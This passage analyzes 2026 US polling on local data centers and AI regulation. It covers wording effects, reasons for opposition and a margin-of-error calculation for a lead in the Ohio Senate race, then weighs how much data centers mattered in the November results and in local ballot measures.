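Other pollsters found more people against a local data center than for one. They include the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, the climate coalition America Is All In (2026), and Fox News, whose Ohio results appeared in the Genesee Sun (2026). A data center was the least popular of ten possible developments in a survey that ITIF ran with the consulting group Public First, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). This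 Public First is a different organization from the political network that Anthropic funds.

| Poll on a local data center | When (2026) | Sample | Question mentioned AI | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | Yes | 27% | 71% |
| Fox News, in the Genesee Sun | May 28–June 1 | 1,015 Ohio registered voters | Yes | 32% | 65% |
| University of Virginia | June | About 3,200 US adults | Yes | Under 20% | 65% |
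| Echelon Insights | June 11–14 | 1,012 likely voters | Yes | 27% | 62% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | No | 14% | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Volcovici and Lange | Early June | 4,531 people | No | 14% | 57% |
| ITIF and Public First, in Route Fifty | Published in September | Americans | No | 26% | 46% |
| America Is All In | Published in July | Americans | No | 35% | 44% |

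The four questions that mentioned AI all drew more opposition than the four that didn't. The polls differ in other ways too, but Echelon tested the effect of the wording within a single survey. When it described a data center as powering online searches and video streaming, opposition was 53 percent, nine points lower than for an AI data center.

### What people were objecting to

When Gallup asked opponents of data centers for their reasons in April, they cited resource use more often than AI, although the Echelon comparison might suggest that people dislike data centers because they dislike AI. Half mentioned resources, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. About a fifth were worried about the local quality of life, and a similar share about higher bills and other costs. AI accounted for most of the remaining answers.

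Gallup also found that opposition was 26 points higher among people who worried about the environment than among those who didn't. Worry about the price and supply of energy made a difference of only eight points. Both parties' campaign ads focused on electric bills, which may still have been sensible, because worry about bills is common among people who otherwise disagree.

The Annenberg survey shows most clearly that views of AI differ from views of data centers. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to affect the country badly over the next ten years, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. But the two groups opposed a data center in their area at almost the same rate, 64 percent of nonusers and 60 percent of the heaviest users.

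Data centers are also less popular when they would be built nearby. America Is All In found that Americans supported building them in the United States by 43 percent to 34 percent, but opposed them in their own communities by 44 percent to 35 percent. But national support is not well established. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 22 percent said new data centers were good for the country and 48 percent said they were bad, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*. The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026) explains that the pollster also offered "neither good nor bad", which people without a strong view could choose. That option may have reduced the share who chose "good", but it doesn't explain why so many more chose "bad".

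The industry's case for local benefits had some support early in the year. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* (2026), 25 percent of adults surveyed in January said data centers were mostly good for local jobs, and 15 percent said mostly bad. Adults were also more positive than negative about local tax revenue. But only 6 percent said data centers were mostly good for home energy costs, and 38 percent said mostly bad.

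Opinion of AI itself is negative, but less so. In Echelon's June survey, 43 percent thought AI would be more harmful than helpful to humanity and 36 percent thought the opposite. Thirty percent expected AI to make their own lives worse, and 28 percent expected it to make them better. If "agenda" means getting people to use AI, these results are too close to call that agenda unpopular.

Light regulation is much less popular. In Annenberg's poll, 68 percent of respondents, including 58 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 22 percent said it had done about the right amount and 8 percent said it had done too much. Echelon found that 68 percent supported a law barring anyone 16 or younger from using AI. These results support Blaettler more directly than the data center polls do, because they concern the rules that the AI super PACs were trying to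 influence. They don't settle whether voters would let national rules override state laws, because someone who thinks the government has done too little might welcome a strict national law and not mind losing the state ones.

### Conditions or a halt

The closest public test of the NRSC's claim that voters preferred conditions to a halt "by overwhelming margins" is in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards. Its poll of 2,202 registered voters, taken July 17–19, offered three views of data centers:

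- 42 percent said data centers had benefits but should have to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules protecting residents.
- 29 percent said the costs outweighed the benefits and communities should limit construction.
- 14 percent said communities should support construction.

The remaining 15 percent were unsure. Conditions beat limits by 13 points, a clear but not overwhelming lead. The NRSC could fairly add the 14 percent who simply supported construction, since they would presumably choose its hypothetical Republican over a candidate who wanted to stop everything. The split would then be 56 percent to 29 percent. The NRSC could also point out that "limit" is milder than "halt", so a complete ban might have drawn less support. The September poll by Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, gave voters a choice closer to the memo's, and conditions won by 33 points.

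Support for a halt looks higher when pollsters don't offer conditions as the alternative. Nearly half of respondents in a June poll by the consulting firm Milltown Partners supported a temporary construction ban, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). RealClearPolling reported that a plurality of Americans wanted the country to stop building data centers. Many of these people would probably accept strict conditions instead, and many who choose conditions might accept a temporary ban. A one-year moratorium is often meant to allow time to write conditions, so voters may not see a moratorium and conditions as opposites.

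The wording of the conditions also matters. The Center Square's *Local governments should be cautious about data center approvals* (2026) found that 62 percent of 2,585 registered voters wanted local governments to be cautious, while 24 percent wanted them to encourage new data centers. Almost any policy short of open enthusiasm could count as cautious. *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), by Climate Power's pollster, Global Strategy Group, found voters receptive to local data centers that ran on wind and solar power. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, so, like the NRSC, it had reason to prefer a question that made its own condition look popular.

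Echelon's survey also provides a rough test of the remedy the committee proposed to the companies. After asking about local projects, the pollster asked people whether six common criticisms of data centers were true, then had them rate six arguments for data centers. The argument that data centers generate billions in tax revenue for schools and roads convinced the most people, 42 percent. Only 27 percent found the argument that the claim of excessive water use rested on a mathematical error convincing. When Echelon asked again about an AI data center in the community, support had risen from 27 to 31 percent and opposition had fallen from 62 to 58 percent.

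So the arguments helped slightly, even though people had just been thinking about the criticisms. An industry campaign could repeat its case for weeks, but its opponents would be advertising too, and few viewers would be as attentive as someone answering a survey. The result somewhat supports the committee's belief that people were still making up their minds, but it gives more support to Adam Carlson's view that the companies had waited too long.

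### The "dead heat" in Ohio

In August, when the committee was calling the Ohio race a "dead heat", a Fox News poll found Brown ahead 53 percent to 45 percent, the same margin as in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sherrod Brown leads Jon Husted in Ohio Senate poll*. The June sample was 1,015 registered voters, chosen at random from the state's voter file and reached by phone or text message, according to Fox News' *Ohio Senate and Governor* (2026).

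A lead is less certain than either candidate's share. With 1,000 respondents, each candidate's share has a margin of error of about 3 points. But if the poll happened to include too many Brown voters, it would usually include too few Husted voters as well, and both errors would widen the gap. The margin of error for a lead, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is

1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n]

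where p₁ and p₂ are the two candidates' shares and n is the number of respondents. For Brown and Husted, the part in round brackets is 0.98 − 0.08², or 0.9736. Dividing by 1,000, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.061, or about 6 points. Brown's true lead in August could therefore have been anywhere from about 2 points to 14, if the August sample was about the same size as June's.

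This calculation assumes a simple random sample. Pollsters also weight their results, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the electorate, which usually increases the error. Echelon's survey, with almost the same number of people, had a published margin of error of 3.7 points rather than the 3.1 from the simple formula. The same proportional increase would raise the Ohio margin of error to a little over 7 points. An exact tie would still be just outside the range, and chance is a less likely explanation because two Fox News polls showed the same lead. But a mistake in the pollsters' method could have affected both.

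Other polls were closer to the committee's description. AARP (2026), the advocacy group for older Americans, had Brown ahead by 48 to 45 percent in June, and Bowling Green State University (2026) had him ahead by 48 to 42 percent by early October. Brown was probably leading when the committee wrote its memo, but by less than 8 points. The committee may have exaggerated how close the race was, but not by much.

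The same polls cast doubt on its claim that data centers were Husted's biggest problem. The Genesee Sun reported that Ohio voters' leading issues in the June Fox News poll were inflation (43 percent), healthcare (12 percent), and immigration (11 percent). It did not list data centers. Inflation was still the main concern in August.

National polls had similar results. When Echelon asked for the single biggest issue facing the country, 1 percent of respondents chose AI and 29 percent chose the cost of living. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), a July survey of 1,100 likely voters, the top issues were threats to democracy (28 percent) and the economy (27 percent).

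The data center issue could have helped Brown even if few voters named it as their main concern. His supporters blamed Husted for higher electric bills, and a voter persuaded by that might well have told a pollster that the main issue was inflation. The rankings are good evidence that few people voted mainly because of data centers, but they provide little evidence of whether the ads led people worried about prices to blame Husted.

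### The November results

Brown beat Husted on November 3. *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that he led 48.5 percent to 46.6 percent with 88 percent of the estimated vote counted. That 1.9-point lead is much closer to the committee's "dead heat" than to the Fox News poll. At that point, Husted was within two points of his August share, Brown was more than four points below his, and almost 5 percent of the vote had gone to other candidates. Some people who named Brown in the summer may have voted for a minor candidate, or the poll may have overstated his support.

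In a race this close, almost any factor could have been decisive, including data centers, healthcare, Brown's long history in the state, or a good week of canvassing. Any one of these would account for Brown's lead if it switched one voter in a hundred from Husted to him.

Husted was also running in a terrible year for Republicans. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists Democrats with 256 House seats to Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with some races undecided. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Newsweek before the vote that the biggest factor in Ohio was that "Trump's popularity has plummeted."

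Comparing Husted with other Republicans is one way to look for a separate effect. Trump carried Ohio by 11.2 points in 2024, so Brown's lead in the November vote is a shift of about 13 points. A Democrat also won the Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by about 18 points, so the shift there was even larger. Ohio was the state where Democrats had made data centers the center of a Senate campaign, but it didn't move unusually far. Husted also did no worse than the Republican candidate for governor in Bowling Green's October poll, where Brown and the Democratic candidate for governor, Amy Acton, each led by six points.

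These comparisons are crude. Husted may have been a stronger candidate than the others and lost that advantage because of data centers. Vivek Ramaswamy, Acton's opponent, had also promoted data centers, so the issue could have hurt both Ohio Republicans equally. But the results show no obvious sign that data centers hurt Husted in particular.

Exit polling provides the best evidence that voters cared. According to Gage, who cites Politico, an NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is compatible with the June poll, in which 1 percent chose AI as the biggest issue, because a voter can consider several issues major while choosing only one as the biggest. The exit poll figure also combines AI with data centers and doesn't show which way the issue pushed people, so it would include a construction worker who voted Republican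 to protect a data center job.

All five candidates the Guardrails Alliance targeted lost, Gage reports. Husted and most of the other Republicans on such a list of targets would have struggled in November anyway. If the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez was among the five, a wave against Republicans can't explain his defeat, although he and his opponent would have disagreed about much besides AI.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott lost to a Democrat even though he had imposed some of the toughest data center restrictions of any Republican. His new position may still have helped him, since Texas Republicans were losing for other reasons. In the state's Senate race, the Democrat James Talarico led by 20 points with 69 percent of the vote counted.

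The races for governor of Wisconsin and for the Senate in Michigan were poor tests of the issue because the opposing candidates took similar positions. In both states, people who strongly opposed data centers could vote for either party, and supporters of data centers had no obvious candidate.

Analysts disagreed about how much AI had mattered to the results. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) wrote that 2026 was not "the AI election" and that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale wrote that many factors appeared to have driven the results but that AI "stood out as a newly prominent issue". The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to the party's use of voters' growing anxiety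 about AI and technology.

Hashim's view fits the evidence best. AI was prominent throughout the campaign, but that doesn't mean it changed votes. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also distinguishes AI's role in the election from its role in voters' decisions.

### Local ballot measures

Ballot measures avoid most of these difficulties, because people vote on data centers without choosing a party or a senator. Gage counted 41 local measures on data centers in ten states, and 40 of them went against the industry. Hashim, writing the morning after the election, reported more than 30 successful measures to restrict data centers. Some results were probably still coming in when Hashim wrote, and Gage's count may include measures that did something other than restrict construction.

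The places that voted were not typical. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents are already angry enough to organize, or because officials expect trouble over a project. The 40 to 1 record therefore doesn't mean that nearly every American community would vote the same way. But the industry had strong reasons to fight these votes, and it lost almost all of them.

The results also suggest that the local votes the NRSC recommended would severely restrict data centers in places where opponents were organized. A candidate could endorse such votes without supporting a moratorium, and some communities would still get much the same result as under one.

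The memo warned that a defeat for Husted would make politicians elsewhere avoid data centers. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs told investors the morning after the election to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45 percent of planned U.S. data center capacity. Hashim expected new Democratic governors in Texas and Georgia to restrict construction further. Those governors would have had reasons to do so even if Husted had won, since voters in their own states had just elected them.
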